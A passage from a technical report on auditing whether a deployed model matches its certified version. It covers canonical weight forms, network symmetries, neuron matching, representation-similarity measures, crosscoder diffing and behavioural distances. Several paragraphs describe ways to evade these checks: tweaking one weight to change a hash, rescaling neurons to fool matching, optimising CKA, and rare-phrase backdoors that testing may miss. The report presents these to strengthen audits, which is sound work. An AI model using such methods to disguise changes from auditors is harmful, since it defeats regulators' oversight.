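| Copy: (0, 2) | −0.5 | 2 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Copy: (30, 40) | 0.2 | 50 | (0.6, 0.8) | 10 |

Sorting puts (0, 1) before (0.6, 0.8) in both networks. Both then have the same standard form, (0, 1) with −1 followed by (0.6, 0.8) with 10, and so the same hash. For the input (1, 1), all three versions give 13.

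Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, moves the scale into the incoming weights instead, so that every outgoing weight becomes 1 or −1. The first neuron of the same network then has incoming weights (6, 8) and outgoing weight 1, and the second has incoming weights (0, 1) and outgoing weight −1. The choice between the two forms is arbitrary as long as everyone uses the same one, which fits Glukhov's view of model identity as a convention.

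Each step of the procedure leaves the function unchanged, so two networks with the same standard form compute the same function, apart from rounding. Networks with different standard forms may also compute the same function, because they may be related by a symmetry that the procedure doesn't remove. An incomplete list of symmetries therefore leads to needless retests, but it doesn't let a model pass if its function has changed.

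A list of symmetries that wrongly includes a transformation that changes the network's function is more dangerous. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that the product QKᵀ stays the same under the symmetries of an attention head. With rotary encoding, however, hashing that product instead of choosing a standard form would be unsafe. Someone could insert an arbitrary invertible U and its inverse between Q and Kᵀ, which would change the scores between tokens at different positions but not the product, so the certifier would accept a model that behaves differently.

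Rounding can give equivalent networks different hashes even when the list is right. Suppose one file has a neuron with incoming weights (0, 3) and outgoing weight 0.1, and another has (0, 1) with 0.3. In exact arithmetic, both have the standard form (0, 1) with 0.3. In double-precision arithmetic, however, 3 × 0.1 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, so the hashes differ completely.

Rounding every number before hashing may not stop small computing errors from changing the hash. Suppose these errors shift each weight by about 10⁻⁸ and the certifier rounds to four decimal places. About one weight in 10,000 will then round to a different value, or about 100 in a network with a million weights, and a single difference is enough to change the hash. The certifier could instead compare the numbers within a tolerance, but would then have to store the full standard form rather than just a hash.

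### Why sorted forms jump

A small change in the weights can change the sort order, so two nearly identical networks can fail a comparison within a tolerance. Suppose a layer contains two neurons with normalised incoming weights (0.6, −0.8) and (0.6, 0.8). Their first weights tie, so the second weights decide the order, and (0.6, −0.8) comes first. If a little further training changes that neuron's weights to (0.6001, −0.7999), it comes second. A certifier who compares the old and new lists line by line sees −0.8 become 0.8 in one line and 0.8 become −0.7999 in the other. The distance between the lists is about 2.3, although only one neuron's weights changed, by about 0.0001.

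Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that any procedure for putting two or more vectors into a standard order, whatever sort key it uses, must jump somewhere if each vector has at least two numbers. A jump means that a tiny change in the vectors causes a large change in the ordered list. Single numbers can be sorted without jumps, since the sorted list changes only slightly when the numbers do. For example, suppose two neurons have equal outgoing weights, zero biases, and incoming weight vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If we gradually rotate both vectors through half a circle, they end at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so the layer contains the same pair of neurons as at the start and must have the same standard form. But the vectors are never equal during the rotation, so a procedure without jumps would keep the same neuron first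 throughout. That neuron's vector now points the opposite way, so the standard form would have changed, which is a contradiction.

The number of possible jumps grows quickly with the number of tied neurons. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) considers dictionary order when n different vectors share the same first number. Tiny changes to those first numbers can put the vectors in any of n! orders. With ten tied neurons, tiny changes to one network can therefore produce more than three million different standard forms.

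Near-ties are common in trained networks too. *Find the Lady* (De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues, AAAI 2024) ranked the neurons in one layer of an image classifier by the length of their incoming weights. The smallest gap between two lengths was about 10⁻⁵, and quantizing the network disrupted the ranking before it reduced accuracy. The procedure above couldn't sort by length in any case, because normalisation makes all these lengths equal to 1. Kutomanov reviews the alternatives, including biases and the average activity of each neuron on sample data, and finds the same instability in all of them.

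A standard form can support a finding that two networks are the same. If someone has only rearranged the weights, the sorting keys stay the same apart from rounding, and the sort fails only for neurons whose keys agree almost to the last digit. But if the weights have changed, however slightly, the distance between the two sorted forms doesn't measure how much they changed. Kutomanov suggests that similar standard forms indicate similar functions, which is reasonable, but networks with dissimilar forms can also compute similar functions.

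### Spare neurons and hidden symmetries

Some networks contain neurons whose weights aren't fully determined by the function the network computes. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can be anything. If its incoming weights are all zero, it outputs a constant, which could be moved into the next layer's bias. In deeper layers, where a neuron's inputs can all be zero or positive, a neuron is also dead if its incoming weights and bias are all negative, because ReLU then always returns zero. Normalising and sorting leave these arbitrary numbers in the file, so they affect the hash.

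Duplicate neurons cause a similar problem. If two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so 3·ReLU(x) could appear as 1·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x) or as 5·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x). For networks with one hidden layer and one output, Ramakrishnan's "minimal form" merges such neurons and removes the spare ones. In one example, two neurons have incoming weights (4, 4, 4) and (1, 1, 1) and outgoing weights 2 and 3. Their incoming weights point in the same direction, so the neurons merge into one with incoming weights (11, 11, 11) and outgoing weight 1.

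Ramakrishnan also gives a short program that computes the minimal form. As printed, it seems to drop a factor of 2 in this example and return (5.5, 5.5, 5.5). An auditor who followed the text and a provider who ran the program would then get different hashes for the same network. The program also treats two neurons as duplicates only if a certain calculation gives exactly zero. That works for the whole numbers in the paper's examples, but in a trained network, rounding would often make the program miss duplicates.

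The paper's main result concerns symmetries that nobody had fully listed. It proves that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, there is only one kind beyond reordering, rescaling and the treatment of spare and duplicate neurons. It comes from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Ramakrishnan gives two networks that it connects:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

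Every neuron in the second network is the mirror image of one in the first. By the identity, reversing the three neurons changes the total by (x₁ + x₂ − 2) + (−x₁ − 1) + (−x₂ − 1). The variables cancel, leaving −4, which the networks' different final constants offset. For the input (0, 0), both networks give −6. Reordering and rescaling cannot turn one network into the other, so the procedure would give them different hashes. The first network is also a counterexample to a 2023 lemma that had ruled out such hidden symmetries under conditions this network meets.

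This case arises only when the incoming weights cancel exactly. Ramakrishnan proves that almost any small change to the weights eliminates it, along with any duplicate or spare neurons. The procedure therefore removes every symmetry from a network with one hidden layer and generic weights. If two such networks have different standard forms, they compute different functions, unless the difference comes from rounding.

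In deeper networks, reordering and rescaling may not account for all the symmetries. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every ReLU architecture, except those with an input or hidden layer of width one, has a region of weights with no other symmetries. "Most" in the title refers to architectures, so the result does not show that training usually produces weights in that region. The paper also constructs regions in which no neuron is superfluous but the weights can change continuously without changing the function. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which hidden symmetries became rarer as networks grew wider but more common as they grew deeper.

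*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) shows that some of these symmetries span three or more layers, so no list of changes to single layers can be complete. Using a logic with more truth values than true and false, it gives a complete set of the changes that turn one deep ReLU network into an equivalent one. A certifier also needs a practical procedure that brings all equivalent networks to the same standard form. In November 2026, *Flat oceans* (Hofmann, 2026) listed the classes for which researchers have fully characterised when two networks are equivalent. The list includes networks with tanh and related functions, ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and typical three-layer ReLU networks with a bottleneck, but no language models.

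For transformers, the survey by Zhao and colleagues reports a complete description of the symmetries, the weight changes that leave a network's function the same, only for a simplified design. That design is a stack of attention layers without softmax, the step that turns scores into proportions. According to *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026), the question is still open for deep networks with ordinary attention, and Tran and colleagues know of no complete description across the layers of a deep model. A certifier therefore can't conclude that two language models compute different functions just because their standard forms differ.

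### Matching one network to another

A certifier who holds both networks can match each neuron in the reference model to the most similar neuron in the other network, without sorting either one. In the earlier example, the neuron that moved to (0.6001, −0.7999) is still far closer to (0.6, −0.8) than to (0.6, 0.8), so the certifier pairs it correctly and finds a change of about 0.0001. Matching requires access to both sets of weights at once, whereas a provider working alone can compute the hash of a standard form and publish it without revealing the model.

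De Sousa Trias and colleagues tested this idea because reordering neurons destroys some watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the weights used to prove who owns a network. They took nine networks for classifying images, detecting objects and compressing video, and shuffled the neurons in the second-to-last layer. They then damaged the weights by adding random noise, training the network further, quantizing the weights or pruning them, which sets the smallest weights to zero. They matched each original neuron to the shuffled one whose incoming weights pointed in the most similar direction, and counted how many neurons returned to their original places.

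| Change to the network | ResNet-50 (image classifier) | ViT (image transformer) | YOLOv5 (object detector) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training, 10% of the original length | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Quantization to 2 bits | 32% | 100% | 56% |
| Pruning of 91% of the layer's weights | 99% | 100% | 66% |
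| Pruning of 99% of the layer's weights | 81% | 95% | 26% |

Further training had no effect on the matching in any of the nine networks. Other approaches did far worse. In one, the researchers constructed an input to which every neuron would respond with a different strength, so that they could rank the neurons by response. After only 1% of extra training, this ranking put just 10% of the neurons back in place.

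Neurons can be matched correctly even when a network no longer works. After quantizing ResNet-50 to 4 bits, the researchers could return every neuron to its original position, but the network misclassified 99.9% of the test images, compared with 24% before quantization. Conversely, after pruning 91% of the weights in a YOLOv5 layer, they could place only two-thirds of the neurons, although the detector's error rose only from 48.7% to 50%. Matching therefore helps show where a network came from, but it is poor evidence about whether the network still meets a requirement.

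The method can also miss changes in a network's behaviour. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a constant doesn't change their direction, so the match stays perfect, but the network behaves differently unless the next layer is adjusted to compensate. In the paper's demonstration, a vision system stopped detecting pedestrians while every similarity score remained at its maximum. The researchers recommend also checking the lengths of the weight vectors, which would catch this attack but also flag harmless rescaling. Normalising both networks first seems better, because it moves the constant into the outgoing weights. Rescaling that the next layer already compensates for then cancels out, while any other rescaling appears as a change in that layer's weights.

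These tests shuffled only one layer. If someone has shuffled every layer, the certifier has to start from the input, whose order is fixed, and undo each layer's shuffle before matching the next. A mistake in an early layer could then cause mistakes in later ones. The algorithm also chooses the best match for each neuron separately, so it can choose the same neuron twice. Other methods enforce one-to-one pairing.

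Tran and colleagues used such pairing for attention heads, then searched for the invertible changes that bring the matched heads closest together. To test the result, they blended the weights of two networks and measured how much worse the blend performed than the originals. In small image and text models that differed only in a retrained first attention layer, the full method reduced this drop in performance to between 7% and 12% of its original size. Pairing alone usually left well over half of it. When they retrained entire models on large datasets, no alignment they tried eliminated the drop. Matching thus seems to work well for closely related networks, such as a model and its fine-tuned copy, and much less well for networks trained separately.

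### When a certifier would need a standard form

An honest provider that ships the audited file doesn't need a standard form. Hashing the file takes one pass through the data, works for any architecture and requires no list of symmetries. If the provider saves the same numbers in another file format, a hash of the numbers in a fixed order still matches. A standard form has an advantage only in the second row of this table.

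| What happened after the audit | File hash | Hash of the standard form | Matching against the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider shipped the audited file | Same | Same | Shows no change |
| Someone reordered or rescaled neurons | Different | Same, unless rounding interferes | Recovers the rearrangement |
| The provider quantized or briefly fine-tuned the network | Different | Different | Usually recovers the order and shows how far the weights moved |
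| The provider substituted an unrelated network | Different | Different | Should find no good match |

Quantization and fine-tuning change the function a network computes, so they are not symmetries, and a standard form can't remove the differences they cause. They are also among the most common reasons a deployed model differs from the audited one. Kutomanov hopes that standard forms will simplify certification, but this limits how much they can help, at least for exact comparison. Kutomanov's own method describes neurons by the inputs that activate them rather than by their weights, so it compares internal activity.

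Providers sometimes have legitimate reasons to rearrange weights. *GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates the value and output matrices of language models to reduce extreme values, so that quantization does less damage. *GaugeRoPE* (2026) rotates pairs of query and key coordinates and builds the rotations into the weights before deployment, so they add no computation at run time. With GaugeQuant, however, the provider then quantizes the rotated weights, so the file that users receive no longer has the audited model's standard form.

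Such a provider could tell the certifier which rotations it applied. The certifier would apply them to the reference model and compare the result with the new file, within a tolerance for rounding. This check needs no sorting or complete list of symmetries, and it avoids near-ties. If the provider also shares its quantization program, and the program is deterministic, the certifier can rerun that step too and compare ordinary hashes. A standard form would help mainly if the provider had lost the record of what it did.

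Networks that are equivalent under an exact symmetry can still behave differently in practice. *Same Function, Different Gradients* stresses that the symmetries of attention are exact in real arithmetic, which computers don't use. In a common 16-bit format, for example, the largest number is 65,504. If someone multiplies a neuron's incoming weights by 1,000 and divides its outgoing weights by 1,000, a result that used to be 100 becomes 100,000, which the format can't hold. The two networks have the same standard form, but the rescaled one fails. Quantization can also affect two rearranged copies differently, which is why GaugeQuant rotates the weights. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* adds that standard training methods don't preserve these symmetries, so retraining two rearranged copies on the same data can produce different models. This could matter under a change plan approved in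 advance, if the regulator assumed that retraining would start from the audited weights.

Standard forms might also help to expose a disguised copy. Suppose a company shuffles and rescales the neurons of another developer's model and presents it as its own, perhaps to hide that an earlier audit found the model unsafe. The copy's file hash would differ from the original's, but the hashes of their standard forms would match. A company that knew of this test could easily defeat it by changing one weight in the sixth decimal place, which would change the standard form's hash without noticeably affecting the outputs. Matching the two networks' neurons would still reveal the copy, because such a small change barely affects the similarity between neurons. To do this, an authority would need both the suspect's weights and the original developer's.

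## Comparing the internal activity of two networks

An auditor who holds the weights of both the reference model and the served model can run them on the same inputs, record the activity in a chosen layer of each, and compute how similar the two records are. A hash shows only whether something changed, but a similarity score measures degree, so in principle it could distinguish a light fine-tune from a substituted model.

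For n inputs and a layer of d neurons, the reference model gives a table X with n rows and d columns, in which row i is the representation of input i. The served model gives a second table, Y. Subtracting one table from the other doesn't work, because the third neuron in one network may have the same function as the tenth in the other. Every measure therefore ignores some differences between the tables. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues recommend a measure that ignores exactly the changes that leave two representations equivalent in the given context, so the auditor has to decide what counts as equivalent before choosing a measure.

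### Two ways to score a pair of layers

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which has become the most popular measure. It compares which inputs each network treats as alike, so it doesn't need to match any neurons. The auditor first subtracts each neuron's average from its column. The product XXᵀ is then an n × n table showing how similar each pair of inputs is inside the first network, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. CKA measures how well the two tables agree, from 0 to 1. Its usual, linear version is

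CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

CKA stays the same if someone reorders the neurons, rotates or reflects the whole space, multiplies all the activity by one number or adds a constant to a neuron. It changes if someone rescales neurons by different factors, even though this can be done in a ReLU network without changing its output. Suppose four inputs produce the activations (2, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 0) in a layer with two ReLU neurons. Someone triples the second neuron's incoming weights and bias and divides its outgoing weights by three. The new network computes the same function as the original, but the CKA between the two layers is 0.78. Normalising the neurons' weights first would avoid this, and the survey also lists a variant of CKA designed for ReLU networks.

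Alignment-based measures instead turn one table until it fits the other as closely as possible. The orthogonal Procrustes distance is

D(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q, which include reorderings of the neurons. There is a closed formula for the answer: D² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. In its plain form the distance ignores only rotations, reflections and reorderings. If the auditor first centres both tables and scales them to length 1, it also ignores added constants and overall scale, and D² lies between 0 and 2. For the two networks in the example, D² is then 0.21.

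The Procrustes distance also has an advantage for tracking a series of updates because it obeys the triangle inequality. On a fixed set of inputs, the distance from the reference model to the latest version is at most the sum of the distances between successive versions. CKA doesn't obey the triangle inequality, as Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) note in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, so small changes in CKA at each update don't put the same simple limit on the total change.

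Some older measures ignore every invertible linear change, such as any mix of rotating and stretching. Kornblith and colleagues show that these measures cannot give meaningful results when a layer has more neurons than the auditor has inputs. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 neurons, an invertible change can turn almost any table into almost any other, so almost all networks look the same.

### Kutomanov's LayerDistance

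Kutomanov, who expects similarity measures to simplify certification and monitoring, proposes one called LayerDistance. It records only whether each ReLU neuron is active, not how strongly, so harmless rescaling doesn't affect it. The procedure for comparing two layers is as follows:

1. Choose a sample of inputs. For each neuron, write a 1 for every input that activates it and a 0 for every other input.
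2. Set aside neurons that are active on all the inputs or on none, and keep only one neuron from each group with identical records.
3. Compute the Jaccard distance between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other. This is 1 minus the number of inputs that activate both neurons, divided by the number that activate at least one. If inputs 1 to 4 activate one neuron and inputs 3 to 5 activate the other, they share two inputs out of five, and the distance is 0.6.
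4. Pair the neurons one to one so that the total distance is as small as possible. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such assignment problems, finds the best pairing.
5. Average the distances of the pairs. The result is 0 if all the paired records are identical and 1 if none of them overlap.

With the two million inputs that Kutomanov considers theoretically justified, the third step takes about eight trillion elementary operations for two layers of 2,048 neurons. MinHash reduces this work by shortening the records. It shuffles the inputs and keeps, for each neuron, the first input in the new order that activates it. Every input that activates at least one of two neurons is equally likely to come first among those inputs, so the probability that both neurons have the same first input equals their overlap. After 512 shuffles, the share in which the two neurons have different first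 inputs is an estimate of their distance. Each comparison then involves 512 numbers instead of two million, though the auditor must still run all two million inputs through both networks.

Kutomanov tested the method on two small networks, each with two inputs, one hidden layer of 32 ReLU neurons and one output. Both were about 99% accurate at deciding whether a point lies inside an ellipse. On 16,000 points spread evenly over a square, the LayerDistance between their hidden layers was 0.1696 with MinHash and 0.1560 with exact distances. Kutomanov interprets this as relatively high functional similarity.

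The distances for individual pairs are more informative than the average. Half of the 32 pairs had distances below 0.1, but two had distances of 0.83 and 0.76, which together make up more than a quarter of the total. The neurons in those two pairs had no real counterparts in the other network, and the algorithm paired them only because every neuron needed a partner. The headline figures also don't match the paper's tables of pairs, where the distances average about 0.18 with either method. If the tables are right, MinHash is even more accurate than it appears from the headline figures.

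A certifier could not yet conclude much from a distance of 0.17. It is unclear whether 0.17 is low, because Kutomanov didn't measure the distance between unrelated networks. Two neurons that each respond to a random half of the inputs have a distance of about 0.67, because both respond to about a quarter of the inputs and at least one responds to about three quarters. But the algorithm can choose among 32 partners for each neuron, so two unrelated networks would probably score well below 0.67. Kutomanov suggests that thresholds could be set on the measure but doesn't propose one. The experiment also compared two separately trained networks, whereas a certifier would usually compare a model with a fine-tuned or quantized version of it.

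LayerDistance also does not penalize neurons without partners. If an update leaves 31 neurons unchanged and revives a dead one, the revived neuron has no partner and drops out of the average, so the distance is 0. Kutomanov acknowledges that the measure could miss new and important neurons this way. It also does not detect changes after the layer, so the two loan-screening networks that differ only in their last layer would be at distance 0.

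The method is also far from ready for current language models. Kutomanov developed it for fully connected ReLU layers and expects attention layers to need a fundamentally new approach. Choosing a representative sample is easy for points in a square but much harder for text, because the auditor can't cover the possible inputs evenly.

### What unrelated networks would score

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, provide a control that works with any similarity measure. They shuffle only the rows of Y, so that one network's response to a cat might be compared with the other network's response to a bridge. Any remaining similarity is due to chance. They repeat this 200 times and set a threshold τ that chance scores exceed at most about 5% of the time. The score s from the unshuffled data becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ) if it exceeds τ, and zero otherwise.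 For example, a raw score of 0.9 with a threshold of 0.8 becomes 0.5.

The correction can be large, because CKA rises with the width of the layers. If two layers of d neurons have random, independent activity on n prompts, the formulas in the paper imply a CKA of roughly d/(n + d). For 4,096 neurons, that is 0.8 with 1,024 prompts and about 0.04 with 100,000. Activity in real networks varies along fewer independent directions, so the effect is usually smaller, but an auditor should still use many more prompts than there are neurons. Searching for the best-matching pair of layers inflates the score further, since the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. The shuffled runs therefore have to include the same search.

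Gröger and colleagues used the control to re-examine the claim that vision and language models develop increasingly similar representations as they improve. They compared 204 pairs of models on 1,024 images with matching texts. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before correction and 0.45 after. For the Procrustes distance, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. It stayed near 0.85 for a measure based only on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours. The chance score of this measure depends on the number of neighbours and inputs but not on the width of the layers, and is about 1% with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

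An auditor could apply the same shuffle to LayerDistance, but a score above chance would show only that the two networks respond to inputs in related ways. Similar inputs tend to produce similar activity in many networks, including ones trained for different purposes. The auditor needs to know whether the served model differs from the reference model more than it would after a harmless update. To find out, the auditor would need comparison models with known changes, such as quantized copies that still meet the requirement and fine-tuned copies that violate it. If the scores of the two groups overlapped, no threshold could separate them.

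### Whether the scores follow behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested whether similarity measures detect damage without reacting to unimportant variation in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). They deleted principal components, the independent directions along which activity varies, from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. To measure the remaining information, they trained a simple classifier on the layer's activity to tell positive from negative film reviews. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletions, compared with 50% for guessing. They considered the damage detectable once the measured distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

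| Measure | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA, based on correlated combinations of neurons | About 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

An auditor who accepted any CKA distance below the usual distance between models with different seeds would have passed a layer that had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. CKA depends mostly on the few directions with the largest variation, so losses in the other directions barely change it. PWCCA responded to the damage sooner, but it also responded too strongly to harmless variation. The PWCCA distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

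In a larger test, Ding and colleagues checked whether pairs of representations that were farther apart also differed more in performance. The table gives the rank correlations between distance and performance difference, where 1 means that the two orderings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| What varied between the language models | Performance compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
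|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed and layer | Classifying film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training seed and deleted components | Classifying film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Trick sentences that invite a false inference | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

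The third row is the closest to an audit of an updated model, because all 100 models were fine-tuned copies of the same original. They performed about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the trick sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The measures detected part of this difference from activity recorded only on ordinary sentences, which is encouraging for an auditor who doesn't know in advance which inputs will cause trouble. But a correlation of about 0.5 is too weak to base a pass mark on, and in the last two rows the measures were of little use.

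*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a broader benchmark of 24 measures, covering 14 architectures and seven datasets. Two of its six tests check whether the scores follow differences in accuracy or in individual outputs. The other four check whether a measure can distinguish models trained on different proportions of false labels, models that rely on different clues, models trained with different amounts of altered data, and layers at different depths. No measure did well throughout. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for networks that process graphs.

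The test on clues is especially relevant to regulators, who may want to know whether a model has begun to rely on something it shouldn't. The researchers planted clues to the right answer in the training data and varied how often the clues were correct. In one image classifier, CKA separated the groups of models perfectly (a score of 1.00). In BERT it scored only 0.38, and the best measures reached 0.64. For the same BERT models trained on ordinary data, CKA had a rank correlation of 0.48 with differences in output probabilities but −0.06 with differences in accuracy. Even the best-ranked measure for language models could therefore miss the kind of change a regulator cares about.

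CKA can also fall sharply when a network's outputs stay the same. Davari and colleagues prove that CKA between a table of representations and a copy falls when some rows of the copy are moved far away in one direction. If the next layer ignores that direction, the outputs don't change. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 100 and only one typical row moved, their formula shows CKA falling towards about 0.001. They also describe an optimisation procedure that can raise or lower the CKA between networks without substantially changing what the networks do. A dishonest provider could presumably use it to make a modified model resemble the certified one.

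One alternative is model stitching, which joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small trained connecting layer. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares stitching with CKA on two image datasets and finds CKA harder to interpret, because its values have no intuitive meaning. The two methods can also disagree considerably on inputs constructed to produce the same internal activity in the first network as the original test images. The accuracy of a stitched network is easier to interpret. If the network is accurate when the served model's first half is joined to the reference model's second half, the first half still supplies the information that the second half needs. However, the trained connecting layer may compensate for a fault in the served model, so the test can miss it.

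### Finding out what changed

An auditor can't tell from a single score where two networks differ. Neighbour-based measures help somewhat, because they score each input separately before averaging. If only two of an input's ten nearest neighbours in the reference model are also among its ten nearest in the served model, the auditor can examine that input and others like it. With model diffing, the auditor can go further and look for concepts that only one model represents, or that the two represent differently.

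*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this with a crosscoder, an additional network trained to describe the activity of two models with one list of features. For each token, the crosscoder chooses strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero, and uses the same strengths to reconstruct the activity of both models:

activity of model A ≈ f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + …

activity of model B ≈ f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + …

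Each feature i has one vector for each model, pᵢ and qᵢ. If both vectors are sizeable, the models share the feature. If qᵢ is close to zero, the feature helps describe only model A. Researchers then read the passages that activate such a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "refuses a request" or "mentions a date". The paper also tests a "dedicated feature" version of the crosscoder, which reserves some features for a single model.

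The paper compares Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. For each pair, the researchers trained crosscoders on 100 million matched pairs of activity records from the models' middle layers, using equal parts web text and chatbot conversations. They allowed about 200 active features at a time and rescaled the activity so that neither model would dominate. When a feature's label implied a difference in behaviour, they tested it by steering. They added the feature's vector to the model's activity and checked whether the model's answers changed as expected from the label.

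Model diffing has an advantage over CKA and LayerDistance because steering tests whether a difference inside the models affects what they do. Model diffing also works across architectures, so it would suit a case like CERRE's hiring tool, whose vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. Suppose the crosscoder finds a feature in the new model that responds to employment gaps and has no counterpart in the old one. The auditor can write pairs of applications that differ only in such a gap and measure how the tool ranks them. The finding would then depend on the rankings, so the feature's label wouldn't have to be exactly right.

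Diffing can still miss changes. A crosscoder trained on middle layers may miss a difference that arises in later layers. It also reconstructs the activity only approximately, so a change may lie in the part it fails to reconstruct. If a model was altered to misbehave after one rare phrase, ordinary web text and conversations might never trigger the misbehavior. The auditor also needs access to the activity of both models and has to train a new crosscoder for each pair.

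These errors do less harm if the auditor uses the comparison to choose further tests. A misleading feature then wastes some testing time, whereas a misleading pass mark could let a non-compliant model through. Crosscoders and similarity scores are therefore better used to direct the auditor to the parts of the model that changed. The auditor should use them to add tests, not to remove any. A provider might cite a crosscoder that found no new features as grounds for skipping safety tests under the Blue Guide, but the auditor should still rerun those tests because a crosscoder can miss so much.

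## Measuring how far a model's behaviour has moved

An auditor can compare two networks by their outputs without matching their neurons, because an output such as "approve" means the same thing for both. As Klabunde and colleagues point out, the auditor can often do this without seeing inside either model. The auditor still has to choose the inputs and decide what counts as a difference, and both choices can change the result.

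### Counting disagreements

The simplest measure is the share of inputs on which the two models give different top answers, which *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) calls churn. If the reference model errs on 3% of cases and the served model on 4%, the churn is at most 7%, because the models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. It is at least 1%, because their error rates differ by that much. Accuracy figures alone can't narrow this range, so the auditor should also keep the model's individual answers for later comparison.

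Churn is the right number for arguments like the earlier one about a 5% cap on errors. It is less useful for judging whether two models are related, because accurate models agree often in any case. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate, with independent errors, are both right or both wrong on 82% of inputs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). At 50% accuracy the figure is 50%. A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

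k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here "agreement" means that both models are right or both are wrong. If the two 90% classifiers agree on 91% of inputs, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. For independent models, k is about 0.

Other measures are based on whether the outputs of two models rise and fall together. Farmahinifarahani and Lopes (2023), in *Black Boxes, White Noise*, tested this approach on classifiers from a collection of 56,355 that they gathered from GitHub. They fed the models random numbers between −1 and 1 instead of real images or texts. Spearman's rank correlation, which depends on the order of the outputs and not their size, distinguished similar from dissimilar models with 94% accuracy. The method could help an investigator who suspects that a model is a copy but has no suitable test data.

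Farmahinifarahani and Lopes consider exact equivalence of limited interest. They argue that two functions are clearly doing something very similar if one always returns double the other's output. Treating such functions as similar is reasonable when looking for copies but could be dangerous in certification. If system A in CERRE's hospital started doubling its risk scores, the new scores would correlate perfectly with the old ones, but a patient previously scored at 6% would now score 12%, above system C's 10% threshold.

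### Capability profiles

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) commissioned an external study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), on when a modified general-purpose model should count as a new one. The study, which doesn't represent the Commission's position, focuses on how much the model's behaviour has changed. Like Glukhov, Pacchiardi and colleagues think no objective fact settles when a modified model becomes a new one, and they leave the threshold to policymakers.

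Their preferred method compares capability profiles, which are lists of four numbers giving a model's level in each of four domains. A companion study, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, defines the domains: attention and scanning; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Evaluators label each test question by how much it demands of each ability, then estimate the model's level in each domain from its share of correct answers at each level of difficulty.

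The L1 distance between two profiles is the sum of the absolute differences in the four levels. The L∞, or Chebyshev, distance is the largest of these differences. The two can rank the same changes differently, as these invented cases show.

| Change from the reference model's profile | L1 distance | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning rises by 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reasoning and comprehension each rise by 1 | 2 | 1 |
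| All four levels rise by 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Reasoning rises by 2 | 2 | 2 |

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose L1 because it counts every change and can add up over a series of updates. If one update raises reasoning by 1 and the next raises comprehension by 1, each has an L1 distance of 1, and the total is 2. The largest difference is 1 after the first update and stays at 1 after the second. But L1 distances add up only if later updates don't reverse earlier ones. If the second update lowers reasoning by 1 instead, the two steps still sum to 2, although the model's profile is back where it started.

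L1 can also be the same for a slight improvement in every ability and a large jump in one, though the jump would probably worry a regulator more. Calculating the largest difference as well would require no further tests.

### CAPA, a comparison question by question

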